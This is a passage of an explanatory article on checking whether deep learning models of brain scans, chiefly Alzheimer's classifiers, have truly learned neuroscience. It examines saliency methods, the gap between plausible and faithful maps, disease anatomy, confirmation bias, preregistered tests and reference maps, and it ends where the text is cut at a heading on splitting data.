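# Checking whether deep learning models of brain scans have learned real neuroscience

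## What it means to call a model's learned pattern biologically plausible

Deep neural networks can sort brain scans by diagnosis, or estimate a person's age from a scan, without anyone specifying which parts of the brain to measure. To find out what such a network has learned, researchers usually compute a saliency map (or heatmap), an image that scores each point of the scan for its supposed influence on the output. When the high scores fall on regions that neurologists already associate with dementia or ageing, papers tend to call the learned pattern "biologically plausible". The phrase combines several claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

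Slimi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) make a typical claim of biological plausibility in *Biologically inspired hybrid model for Alzheimer's disease classification using structural MRI*. They trained a network on MRI slices from ADNI, a large Alzheimer's research collection, to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease, people with mild cognitive impairment (memory or thinking problems short of dementia) and healthy people. It reached 99.58% accuracy. The heatmaps highlighted the hippocampus, a structure in the inner temporal lobe needed for forming memories, and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Slimi and colleagues concluded that the network's decisions were "biologically plausible and grounded in clinical imaging markers". But they also list as a limitation that the model does not show which features, such as hippocampal atrophy, drive its decisions.

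Other papers reason the same way. *Comparative analysis of multiple deep learning models with mitigation-driven approaches* cites heatmap scores of 0.93 in the hippocampus and 0.87 in the temporal lobes as support for the biological plausibility of a network that detects 69% of Alzheimer's cases. *Speech and sMRI as multimodal biomarkers for early detection of Alzheimer’s disease* calls the regions that such maps highlight "precisely the regions of earliest and most severe neurodegeneration". *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Munroe, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 75 studies and found that 26 had not validated their maps. Another 31 had done so only qualitatively, often by comparing the highlighted regions with those in earlier publications, and 18 had made a quantitative comparison.

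### Four claims in one

The inference from "the heatmap lights up the hippocampus" to "the network has learned the disease" needs all of the following:

1. The map is faithful: its high scores mark what the model used to reach its output.
2. The model relies on the anatomy at that spot, such as the size of the hippocampus, and not on something else that happens to sit there in the image.
3. Alzheimer's disease alters that anatomy.
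4. The model has therefore learned something biological.

Neuroanatomy can settle whether the disease shrinks the hippocampus. It cannot settle whether a particular network measures the hippocampus.

A map can faithfully show which locations a model uses without showing that the model relies on anatomy, because one location can hold several kinds of information. High scores over the hippocampus might reflect its volume or its brightness relative to the surrounding tissue, and that brightness depends partly on the scanner.

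A network can also have good reason to use a feature that the disease doesn't affect. Head size alone is almost useless for identifying dementia, but it helps in interpreting the volume of the hippocampus, since a volume that is normal for a small head may be low for a large one. For this reason, *Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease based on brain morphological changes* (Rezaei, Mohammadikhaveh and colleagues, 2026) expresses brain volumes relative to the total volume inside the skull. If a network learned to make the same correction, a faithful map would highlight whatever it used to estimate head size. Statisticians use the term "suppressor" for a feature like this, which carries no information about the label but helps the model remove noise from a feature that does.

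*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (2026) computed saliency maps for several diseases, masked the top-scoring regions, and found that the predicted probability of disease then fell more rapidly. This is some evidence that the model relied on those regions, but masking also produces images unlike any in the training data, and Munroe and colleagues warn that this unfamiliarity can itself change the output. For Alzheimer's disease, the top regions included the amygdala, the lateral ventricle, the medial superior frontal gyrus and the precentral gyrus. The paper calls these well-established regions of early cognitive impairment, but the precentral gyrus is the primary motor cortex, which Alzheimer's pathology reaches late. So although the model may well have relied on the precentral gyrus, the paper's claim about its role in early impairment is doubtful.

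Concluding that a network has "learned something biological" is the largest inferential step, because the network learns to reproduce a label, usually a clinician's judgement. Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, trained their models on scans from NACC, a US repository whose diagnoses rest mainly on clinical, cognitive and functional assessments. Such judgements are fallible. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* puts the sensitivity of diagnosis in living patients at 71–87% and its specificity at 44–71%. A network that does measure the hippocampus may have learned only that small hippocampi are associated with the label, which clinicians already knew. Martin and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Bloch and Friedrich,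 in which models using a list of regional volumes reached 89.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in patients and in controls), while networks using the whole scan reached 83.6%. So even if the first three claims hold, the network may be a slightly worse way of measuring atrophy than a list of regional volumes.

### What goes into the network

Most of these models work on T1-weighted MRI scans, in which white matter (the brain's wiring) looks bright, grey matter (mostly cell bodies, much of it in the cortex) looks darker, and the fluid in and around the brain looks nearly black. Each scan is a grid of voxels (3D pixels), which are often about 1 mm on each side. Loss of brain tissue appears as thinner cortex, smaller structures and wider fluid spaces.

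Heads differ in size and position, so researchers first register each scan, using software to fit it to a template, an average brain in standard coordinates. Martin and colleagues applied an affine registration, which shifts, rotates, scales and shears the whole head at once. Rezaei and colleagues also warped each brain locally to match the template. Local warping can erase the shrinkage that a model should find, so they multiplied the warped tissue maps by a factor that records how much the warp stretched or compressed each spot. Averaging heatmaps over many people also requires registration, because the average makes sense only if a given coordinate holds the same structure in all of them.

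Skull-stripping software locates the edge of the brain and removes the skull, scalp and other non-brain tissue from the image. In *Rostral associations of MRI atrophy of the amygdala and entorhinal cortex*, Miller, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a neural network for this and inspected every result by eye. Martin and colleagues left the skull in. An atlas then divides the template into named regions, so researchers can total the saliency in the hippocampus or any other structure.

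Some models take as input a connectome, a table of connection strengths between atlas regions, rather than a brain image. Researchers derive a structural connectome from diffusion MRI, which traces white-matter fibres by measuring the direction in which water moves. A functional connectome comes from functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as regional activity changes. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically Plausible Brain Graph Transformer*, built functional connectomes by correlating the activity of every pair of regions and dropping the weak correlations. The 90 regions they used for ADNI give 4,005 pairs. Regions whose activity rises and falls together form canonical networks such as the default mode network. Shaikh, Jeyabose and Arjunan (2025), in *Deep learning for Alzheimer’s disease*, note that disruption of this network often precedes gross atrophy, which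 makes canonical networks a natural standard for judging connectome models.

Three types of network are most common. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image, with early layers responding to edges and textures and later ones to larger patterns. A graph network treats the regions of a connectome as nodes and combines each node's values with those of the nodes it connects to. A transformer cuts its input into pieces (patches of an image, or regions of a connectome) and computes, for every pair of pieces, an attention weight that sets how much one draws on the other. An attention weight controls how information mixes inside the network but does not measure what the final answer depended on. Even so, the weights are easy to read as an explanation because they are part of the computation. One common procedure, attention rollout, multiplies them through all the layers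 to trace information from input to output. Munroe and colleagues describe whether attention amounts to importance as an ongoing debate.

The word "attention" also causes confusion. Slimi and colleagues call their heatmaps attention maps, and *Comparative analysis of multiple deep learning models with mitigation-driven approaches* reports "attention weights" for each region, but both papers compute these scores from gradients.

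### How an explanation method turns a scan into a map

Explanation methods are procedures that compute saliency maps. Four recur in this literature. Each takes a trained network, a scan $x$ and the score $S_c$ that the network gives to a class $c$, such as "Alzheimer's disease", and distributes credit for that score over the voxels.

SmoothGrad builds on the gradient $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the score would change if voxel $i$ became slightly brighter. Raw gradient maps are noisy, because voxels with nearly the same intensity can have quite different gradients. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the scan, adds fresh random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages them:

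$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial S_c(x+\varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

Many implementations take absolute values before averaging. The result shows how sensitive the model's score is to each part of the scan, which can differ from how much that part contributed to the score. If atrophy is so severe that the score has levelled off near its maximum, slightly more or less atrophy barely changes the score, so the gradient in that region can be close to zero even though the atrophy produced the high score.

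Input × Gradient multiplies the gradient at each voxel by the voxel's intensity, giving $x_i \cdot \partial S_c/\partial x_i$. The maps look sharper than raw gradients. In a purely linear model, the products add up to the score, apart from a constant, so each product is that voxel's contribution. Deep networks are not linear, so this interpretation is only approximate for them. The multiplication also makes the map depend on how researchers scale the image. If black equals zero, a black voxel scores zero however strongly the network responds to it, which is a problem for dark regions such as the fluid-filled ventricles. Researchers sometimes combine methods. For example, *AdaptAD* (2026), which adapts a large pretrained network to the staging of Alzheimer's disease, averages the absolute value of gradient times input over noisy copies of each scan.

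Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network instead of on the voxels. Such a layer holds a set of activation maps $A^k$, each a coarse image of where one learned pattern occurs in the scan. Grad-CAM takes the average gradient of $S_c$ with respect to each map as that map's weight $w_k$, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero:

$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

Software then enlarges the Grad-CAM result to the size of the scan and lays it on top. Enlarging it produces soft blobs and limits how much detail anyone can read from them. Slimi and colleagues nonetheless report that their gradient-weighted maps single out CA1, a thin subfield of the hippocampus, on slices 128 pixels wide.

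LRP, short for layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the score and hands it backwards through the network. Every unit passes the relevance it has received to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. In the simplest version, a unit $j$ with activation $a_j$ and connections $w_{jk}$ to units $k$ in the next layer receives

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\,R_k$$

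This rule keeps the total score the same from layer to layer, so the final voxel scores sum to the output score if we ignore the constants that networks add at each unit. Other versions change the proportions to suppress noise or favour positive evidence. The choice of version affects the resulting map, so two papers that both report "LRP maps" may have computed rather different things.

### Plausible maps and faithful maps

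All four procedures return an image for any network, including one with random weights, so researchers judge the quality of the image separately, by its plausibility and its faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models whose definitions are widely used, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In brain imaging, a plausible map is one that agrees with existing knowledge of anatomy or disease. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases. For example, someone who expects the hippocampus to be involved will find a map that highlights it convincing.

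The two properties vary independently, so there are four combinations.

| | Faithful | Not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The saliency that *AdaptAD* reports is richer in the hippocampus and ventricles of patients than of healthy people, and the map changes when researchers reset the weights that training had adapted. | A guided-backpropagation map traces the outline of the ventricles, and would do so for an untrained network as well. |
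| Implausible | A map highlights the rim of the brain because the network relies on the outline that skull-stripping left behind. | The average Grad-CAM map of Martin and colleagues has saliency outside the brain, probably as an artefact of enlargement or of the chosen layer. |

The *AdaptAD* entry is more a candidate than a proven case. Resetting the adapted weights produced a group map that correlated with the original at only 0.22, so the map depends on what the network learned in training. This dependence is necessary for the map to be faithful, but it isn't enough to show that it is.

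Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network. Munroe and colleagues report that it still produces convincing pictures after researchers randomise a model's weights or its training labels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same point about edge detectors, which can yield a plausible "explanation" that has nothing to do with how the model predicts. Brain structures have clear edges, and Alzheimer's disease affects several of these structures.

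The skull-stripping entry is the most likely to mislead researchers. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* calls the problem the pitfall of plausibility. If a model works in an implausible way, a faithful map of it has to look wrong. A research group that tries several explanation methods and keeps the one with the most anatomically sensible maps will therefore discard the method that could have revealed a faulty model. The group is left with a plausible but unfaithful map, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* considers possibly the worst case when someone will act on the interpretation. Its example is a judge reading a prediction of reoffending, and a neurologist reading a heatmap is in much the same position.

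### The anatomy that the checks rely on

Pathologists recognise Alzheimer's disease by tangles of the protein tau inside neurons and plaques of the protein amyloid-β between them. The two kinds of deposit begin in different parts of the brain.

Pathologists use the Braak stages to describe how tau spreads. According to *Clinicopathological features of primary tauopathies*, tangles in stages I–II are confined to the entorhinal cortex and the adjoining transentorhinal strip. By stages III–IV they have reached limbic regions, including the hippocampus, and in stages V–VI they occupy the association areas of the neocortex, which combine information from different senses and functions. *Tau in Alzheimer's disease* places still earlier deposits in the brainstem. The boundaries between stages are not perfectly sharp, and Miller and colleagues describe the hippocampus as already involved in stages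 I or II.

Amyloid spreads in nearly the reverse order. *In vivo staging of regional amyloid progression* used PET, which images a radioactive tracer, in middle-aged and older people at raised risk of Alzheimer's. Deposits appeared first in the cortical midline, the lateral temporo-parietal association areas and the inferior temporal lobe. They then reached the remaining association cortex, the striatum and the primary sensory-motor areas, and finally the medial temporal lobe and thalamus. The Thal phases, which pathologists apply at autopsy, also start in the neocortex but place the hippocampus earlier, in the second of five phases.

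T1-weighted MRI shows tissue loss but not amyloid or tau. *Tau deposition patterns within the medial temporal lobe* notes that tau is more closely associated with neurodegeneration than amyloid is. A hippocampal heatmap from a T1 scan therefore fits the order in which tau spreads, but it is not evidence about amyloid. Papers that report agreement only with "Alzheimer's pathology" don't specify which pathology they mean.

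Miller and colleagues measured rates of volume loss in 1,019 ADNI participants and 130 people from a second cohort, BIOCARD, and found that the amygdala, entorhinal cortex and transentorhinal cortex change earlier than the hippocampus. They also cite earlier work in which entorhinal atrophy began to accelerate almost ten years before the onset of mild cognitive impairment. It is reasonable to expect a model of established dementia to highlight the hippocampus. But for a model said to detect the earliest stage, saliency that extends to the neighbouring structures fits the evidence better than saliency confined to the hippocampus.

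Some patients do not follow the sequence. *Multimodal and longitudinal characterization of distinct tau and atrophy clusters* grouped patients by their tau PET scans and found limbic, posterior and left-temporal patterns, and one that spares the medial temporal lobe. For a patient in the last group, a map without the hippocampus could be correct.

Healthy people can have tau in the same places. Braak, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence and trajectory of early Alzheimer's disease-related tau inclusions*, examined the brains of 308 cognitively unimpaired people who had tau tangles but no amyloid deposits. There were 135 people in stage I, 90 in stage II and 83 in stage III, with mean ages of 57, 70 and 75. Braak and colleagues regard this as the early course of Alzheimer's disease, though the cases also meet the definition of primary age-related tauopathy, a label for tangles without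 plaques in older brains. According to *Tau deposition patterns within the medial temporal lobe*, the spread of tau into the neocortex depends on amyloid. Tau in the entorhinal cortex is therefore a better indicator of age than of dementia.

Ordinary ageing changes the T1 image too. Long-term studies summarised by Rezaei and colleagues show that even exceptionally healthy older people lose grey and white matter volume. The cortex thins, and the ventricles expand into the space left by lost tissue. Many older people also develop white matter hyperintensities, patches of damage that mostly reflect disease of the small blood vessels. They are named for looking bright on another type of scan, but they look dark on T1 images, and software can mistake them for grey matter. In patients with severe hyperintensities, an older study cited by Rezaei and colleagues found 4–5% of brain voxels misclassified,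 with grey matter overestimated by 6% and white matter underestimated by 7–8%.

A network's reliance on the ventricles is weak evidence that it has learned features specific to Alzheimer's disease. In the training data of Martin and colleagues, the patients averaged 73.5 years and the healthy participants 68.3, so their ventricles would probably have differed somewhat even without dementia. The same finding would be a good sign in a brain-age model, which estimates a person's age from the scan.

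### Networks designed to resemble the brain

Papers in this field also use "biologically plausible" to describe a network's design. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary transformers treat all brain regions alike, whereas real brain networks have hubs that carry much of the traffic and modules of regions that work closely together. Their model builds in both. They score how hub-like a region is by disturbing its connections and computing how much an entropy measure of the whole graph changes. They capture modules by grouping strongly connected regions with a standard clustering algorithm and training the network to give regions in the same group similar internal representations. Their model outperformed the comparison models at classification on autism, ADHD and Alzheimer's datasets.

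That result supports the design as an aid to classification, but it doesn't show what the trained model uses to tell patients from controls. Hubs and modules exist in both groups, and a model that represents them can still classify people by something else, such as how much they moved in the scanner. Only an analysis of the trained model could show what it uses.

Slimi and colleagues use the phrase in both senses. Part of their network consists of spiking units, which are simplified nerve cells. Each unit has a voltage $V$ that drifts towards its input $I$ according to $V_{t+1}=0.95\,V_t+0.05\,I_t$, fires when $V$ reaches 1, and then resets. The network runs for 25 of these steps, which they present as a simulation of how neurodegeneration progresses over time. But the units receive the same 128 numbers at every step, all computed from a single image, so the calculation includes no information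 about change over months or years. With a constant input, the number of times a first-layer unit fires depends only on the size of that input, which makes the unit a staircase-shaped activation function. Slimi and colleagues still rate the model "High" for biological plausibility in their comparison table because of its "neuron dynamics", but that rating would apply equally to the same network trained on images unrelated to the brain.

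## Deciding in advance what would count as agreement with known neuroscience

Comparisons between heatmaps and the literature are often hard to fail because researchers compute the map first, see which regions are bright, and then look for papers that link those regions to dementia or ageing.

Anyone looking for papers to support a heatmap will usually find some, because the literature on Alzheimer's disease implicates so many regions. *Network localization of heterogeneous neuroimaging findings* (2018) showed that different imaging studies of the disease place its effects in different regions. The team analysed 26 studies, according to *Reconcilable Differences* (2018), a news release from BIDMC, the Boston hospital where some of them worked. VUMC (2018), Vanderbilt University's medical centre, reported that no single location was reproducible when the team combined MRI with PET and another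 kind of tracer scan. All the findings did connect to the same set of regions, so the studies were not necessarily wrong.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an atlas has 100 regions, the ten with the highest saliency count as highlighted, and at least one paper has linked each of 30 regions to dementia. Ten regions drawn at random would include at least one of those 30 about 98% of the time, and three on average. If the researchers had instead named a single region beforehand, a random map would have highlighted it only 10% of the time.

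Researchers usually search the literature after they have their results. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (Martin, Townend and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 92 studies published up to March 2022. Of 58 imaging studies, 41 relied on earlier research to judge qualitatively whether their model was using regions specific to the disease. Seven studies designed statistical tests, for example of whether saliency in the hippocampus was correlated with its volume. Three used simulated data, in which the researchers had decided what separated the groups, though at least one of these concerned genetic data rather than scans. None of the 92 had clinicians check the explanations systematically.

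In a newer survey, Munroe and colleagues found 18 quantitative comparisons among 75 neuroimaging studies. This is a larger share than in the earlier review, although the two reviews cover different diseases and count different things. Munroe and colleagues also report that 62 of the 75 studies did not test whether their explanations were stable when the data or the model changed. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a 2026 review, identified 24 studies that explicitly focused on explainability, almost all of which applied an explanation method to a finished model. Martin and colleagues, in their 2026 comparison of explanation methods, still describe their assessment of the maps as "largely qualitative", because no ground truth was available.

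### Why a familiar region is persuasive

People also judge a map more favorably when it matches what they expected. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that the research team noticed this in themselves while preparing a study of saliency maps for text. They considered a map a good explanation when it highlighted the words they would have chosen, and were disappointed when it didn't. They called this tendency "explanation confirmation bias".

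*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) measured a similar effect in experiments with nearly 1,000 people. Participants saw a photograph, such as one of a bird, with a model's prediction and a visual explanation of it. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore carried some information about which prediction was correct, but far less than their persuasiveness suggested.

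Most of these participants were not experts, but the evidence on medical experts gives little reason to expect neurologists to do better. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then repeat the task at least two weeks later with an AI estimate beside each image. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate resembled their own earlier, mistaken one. This experiment tested predictions, not heatmaps, but Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study in which participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. Those participants used AI explanations to justify what they had already decided, and kept to their decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

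People also tend to infer that an AI is correct when its saliency map highlights informative areas, according to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of these maps. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found the same problem with written explanations from language models. People became worse at noticing wrong answers as the explanations became more convincing. Participants rated explanations generated independently of the AI's reasoning as the most helpful for understanding how it had reached its answer.

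For these reasons, even expert clinicians' approval is weak evidence that a model has learned real neuroscience. *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer’s Disease* surveyed five doctors about its heatmaps and other explanations and reported a "100% trust score", although four of the five expressed only conditional trust and wanted further clarification. Even five unconditional endorsements would have shown only that the doctors found the explanations plausible.

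### Choices that can turn a miss into a hit

Researchers make many decisions to get from raw saliency scores to the claim that "the map agrees with known neuroscience". Most of these decisions have several defensible answers, and a researcher who has already seen the map can choose the favourable one without intending to deceive.

- The threshold decides how much of the map counts as bright. A hippocampus that falls short of the top 5% of voxels may still be in the top 10%.
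- The atlas decides where a region ends. A bright patch just beside the hippocampus is a miss if the atlas outlines the hippocampus tightly, and a hit if it has one large region for the whole medial temporal lobe. Munroe and colleagues cite a study of autism in which a finer or coarser atlas changed which features appeared important.
- Averaging can be over voxels or over people. Adding up the saliency in each region favours large regions, whereas taking the mean lets a small one like the hippocampus climb the ranking. An average over patients can also show a bright hippocampus that is absent from most of the individual maps.
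- Researchers choose which bright regions to name. If eight regions light up and three of them fit, the paper can discuss those three. In their 2023 review, Martin and colleagues note that most studies could not assess the other regions that their models highlighted.
- Researchers also choose which papers to cite. The Braak stages support a map with a bright hippocampus. If the hippocampus is dark, a paper on patients whose tau spares the medial temporal lobe can support that instead.

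Researchers also choose the explanation method and the training run, and both choices can change the explanation. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) shows that different methods can give mutually exclusive maps for the same scans. Munroe and colleagues report that networks with identical training but different random starting weights can produce markedly different explanations.

In a 2026 study, Martin and colleagues produced about 60 group maps by applying eleven methods to two types of network and three slice directions (two of the methods worked with only one type of network). They then discarded negative scores, kept the top 10% of pixels, and averaged over everyone the model had labelled as a patient, correctly or not. They disclose all of this, show the maps side by side, and warn that the processing affects the interpretation. But if another group computed the same 60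 maps and published only the best one, readers could not tell how many maps the group had tried.

Discarding negative scores can hide important evidence, because in some methods a negative score marks a region that counted against the diagnosis. If a patient's hippocampus looks healthy and moves the prediction towards "normal", the published map will not show it.

### How much a match is worth

The hippocampus was among the most informative regions in 43 of the 76 studies for which Martin and colleagues give a count in their 2023 review. That is what one would expect if the networks measure atrophy. It is also roughly what one would expect if researchers look for the hippocampus and report it when they find it. The value of a match depends on how often it would occur under each of these accounts, and Bayes' rule shows by how much:

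$$\frac{P(A\mid H)}{P(\text{not }A\mid H)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(H\mid A)}{P(H\mid \text{not }A)}$$

Here $A$ means that the network uses atrophy and $H$ that the hippocampus lights up. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network is as likely to use atrophy as not, so the prior odds are even. Suppose also that the hippocampus lights up in 90% of networks that use atrophy and in 60% of those that do not. The second figure is high because other things can brighten the hippocampus, such as its sharp border with the surrounding fluid. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so a bright hippocampus raises the probability that the network uses atrophy from 50% to only 60%. A prediction that comes true for 90% of networks that use atrophy and 10% of the others has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability from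 50% to 90%.

With the first pair of rates, a failure would be more informative than a success. A dark hippocampus occurs in 10% of networks that use atrophy and 40% of those that don't, so seeing one would lower the probability that a network uses atrophy from 50% to 20%. Researchers who explain away a dark hippocampus are therefore discarding the more informative result.

The free choices described above make a successful prediction weaker evidence, especially when the prediction is a strong one. Suppose they turn half of all misses into successes, whether or not the network uses the known neuroscience. The weak prediction then succeeds 95% of the time if the network uses it and 80% of the time if it doesn't, so a success raises the probability that it does to 54% instead of 60%. For the strong prediction, the rates become 95% and 55%, and a success raises the probability to 63% instead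 of 90%.

Naming more regions adds less evidence when the regions are neighbours. Three independent matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 50% to 77%. Matches in the hippocampus, amygdala and entorhinal cortex would raise it less, because these regions are so close together that a single soft Grad-CAM blob can cover all three.

A prediction is strong only if rival explanations would not lead to the same result. The ventricles are a poor candidate because they also expand in ordinary ageing. Predictions about the difference between two diseases tend to be stronger. In their 2023 review, Martin and colleagues describe a study by Iizuka and colleagues in which a network used scans of blood flow to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies. The network highlighted the cingulate island sign, a patch at the back of the cingulate cortex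 that is better preserved than its surroundings in dementia with Lewy bodies. Age, head size and the outline of the brain are unlikely to produce that pattern, so a team that had predicted it would have had good evidence that the network had learned real neuroscience.

Nobody knows the true rates, but researchers can estimate how often a match occurs without the effect by running the same analysis on null models, such as networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make this kind of comparison for every claimed explanation. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon's brain responding to photographs of people.

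### Writing the plan

Psychology responded to its replication crisis partly with preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this among the reforms that research on neural networks could learn from. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, similarly want researchers to define a correct explanation before they choose a method. There is some precedent in dementia research, where Martin and colleagues registered a protocol for their 2023 review.

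For a network that detects Alzheimer's disease, a plan would fix the following before anyone computes a map on the test scans:

1. The reference map. An example is the difference in grey matter between patients and age-matched controls in a cohort that the network has never seen. The plan should identify the actual file, since "regions known to be involved in Alzheimer's disease" leaves the choice open.
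2. The metric. One option is the rank correlation between saliency and tissue loss across every region of a stated atlas. Using every region removes the choice of which ones to name.
3. The threshold, if the metric needs one, and the other processing steps: the explanation method, the treatment of negative scores, the people to average over and the number of training runs.
4. Regions that should not light up. For early Alzheimer's disease these could include the primary motor cortex, which the pathology reaches late, and the air around the head. Without such regions, a map that is bright everywhere could pass.
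5. Rival explanations, with the map that each one predicts. If the network has really learned age, its map should resemble that of a network trained to estimate age in healthy people. If it relies on the brain's outline, the rim should be bright.
6. The result that would count as failure. The team might agree to report a failure if the correlation with the reference map is no higher than 95% of null models achieve, or if the map is closer to the age map than to the disease map.

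Experts can score the maps blind when a judgement is difficult to reduce to a metric, such as whether a pattern looks like the atrophy of a particular type of dementia. The four-way task of Kim and colleagues is a good template because they designed it to reduce confirmation bias. Participants had to compare several explanations at once and could not see the names of the classes. In a brain-imaging version, each set would contain the map from the dementia network and three decoys: one from a network with random weights, one from a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, and one from a network trained to estimate age. A colleague who takes no part in the scoring would shuffle the maps. An expert who is guessing would pick the right map in about 5 of 20 sets, and would reach 9 or more only about 4% of the time. These figures assume that the sets are independent, so they have to come from different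 training runs or different groups of patients. Success would show only that the dementia maps are plausible, in that they look more like dementia than the decoys do.

Preregistration is less useful when researchers already know what a dataset tends to show. Of the 92 studies in the 2023 review, 67 used ADNI, so anyone who now predicts that the hippocampus will stand out in ADNI has in a sense already seen the result. A prediction about a new cohort, or about a contrast nobody has mapped, is a stronger test. Researchers who want to explore first can use one part of their data for that, write the plan, and then apply it to the part they held back.

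### Where the reference map comes from

A reference map is most useful when it is unlikely to share the network's errors. If the reference map and the network's map come from the same scans, a scanner artefact or registration error can put a bright spot in both, and they will agree for a reason unrelated to disease. The table lists the common kinds of reference, roughly from least to most independent.

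| Reference | What it shares with the training data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regional volumes from the same scans | People, images and artefacts | Can show that saliency follows a region's size, but says little about disease |
| Change between a person's earlier and later scans | Often the same collection, usually ADNI | Includes ordinary ageing and registration errors |
| List of regions from the literature | Often ADNI again, through the cited papers | The researcher picks the papers |
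| Meta-analysis | Mostly other people, but the same reliance on clinical diagnosis | Leaves out effects that did not reach significance |
| PET | Often the same people, with a different measurement | Amyloid and tau do not coincide exactly with tissue loss |
| Autopsy | Sometimes the same people, but neither the scan nor the clinician's judgement | Very few cases, and often years between scan and death |

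Of the 18 quantitative comparisons Munroe and colleagues list, four used a map of change in ADNI participants who went on to develop Alzheimer's disease, made by aligning each person's later scan with the earlier one and subtracting one from the other. Two studies used meta-analyses and one used post-mortem tissue. Several of the rest used outlines of tumours or other lesions, where the right answer is visible in the image, which is rarely the case in dementia research.

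A meta-analysis collects the coordinates that many studies have reported and finds where they cluster. Using an existing meta-analysis leaves the person interpreting the heatmap little choice over which papers to compare it with. But a meta-analysis can still hide a good deal of disagreement between studies. In *Large-scale activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis of parkinsonian disorders*, only 8 of 17 PET studies of Parkinson's disease contributed to the one significant cluster. Most of the underlying studies did not confirm diagnoses by autopsy, so misdiagnoses could have affected the reference map just as they affect a network's training labels.

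PET measures something different from MRI, but it may not be independent of the diagnosis, because experts assign ADNI diagnoses using all the available data on a participant, as Martin and colleagues note in their 2026 study. Autopsy avoids this problem, but the samples are small. The only post-mortem comparison in the 2023 review covered 11 people, too few to support a firm conclusion. For most research groups, the best available reference is probably a meta-analysis or a group comparison from an unrelated cohort, with PET or autopsy data as a further check in the few people who have it.

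### When the map shows something unexpected

If only the regions that everyone expects are accepted, a network might pick up an effect of the disease that nobody has described and have it scored as an error. In their 2023 review, Martin and colleagues worry that relying on earlier literature can inhibit the discovery of new mechanisms. Haufe and colleagues add that human judgement can fail because a model may use complex patterns unknown to experts, or because experts may hold wrong beliefs based on weak evidence.

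If a heatmap highlights a region that the advance plan didn't predict, researchers can report it as a new hypothesis but can't count it as a confirmation. The hypothesis then needs evidence from outside the heatmap, because a shortcut or a suppressor, such as head size, can also make an unexpected region bright.

Researchers can first retrain the network from several random starting points and check, preferably with more than one explanation method, whether the region keeps appearing. If it does, they can look at the scans for artefacts at that spot. Next they can measure the region directly, for instance its volume or thickness, in patients and controls from another cohort, matched for age and sex. A clear difference would suggest that the disease, or something that accompanies it, affects the region.

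If the region's measurement does not differ between patients and controls, the researchers can test whether the region is a suppressor by adding that measurement to a simple model that already contains hippocampal volume. A suppressor should improve the model even though it cannot separate patients from controls on its own. If the measurement doesn't improve the model either, the network may be using a property that volume and thickness don't capture, such as brightness or texture, and a shortcut becomes more likely.

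The new cohort matters because any of the many regions in the first one could have produced a surprising result. With a 90-region atlas and the usual 5% significance level, four or five regions would show a "significant" difference by chance. In the new cohort, the team has only one region to test and can name it in the plan.

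## Ruling out shortcuts in the scans and their preprocessing

A network can use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't a sign of the disease, even when a faithful heatmap highlights the hippocampus. For example, if most patients were scanned on one scanner and most controls on another, a network could separate the groups by the brightness of the hippocampus, which depends partly on the scanner.

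People can miss a shortcut in a saliency map even when they know what it is. Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, deliberately trained Alzheimer's classifiers on data in which diagnosis was associated with sex or race. At first they had difficulty finding any pattern in the Grad-CAM maps showing that the networks were using these attributes. Sex and race have no obvious location in a brain scan, so these shortcuts are harder to spot than those in photographs, where a map highlights the background if a network identifies water birds by the water behind them.

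Researchers therefore have to look for shortcuts by experimenting on the data and the model before interpreting a map. The order of the checks matters because, for example, a mistake in splitting the data inflates every accuracy that later checks compare.

### Splitting the data by person

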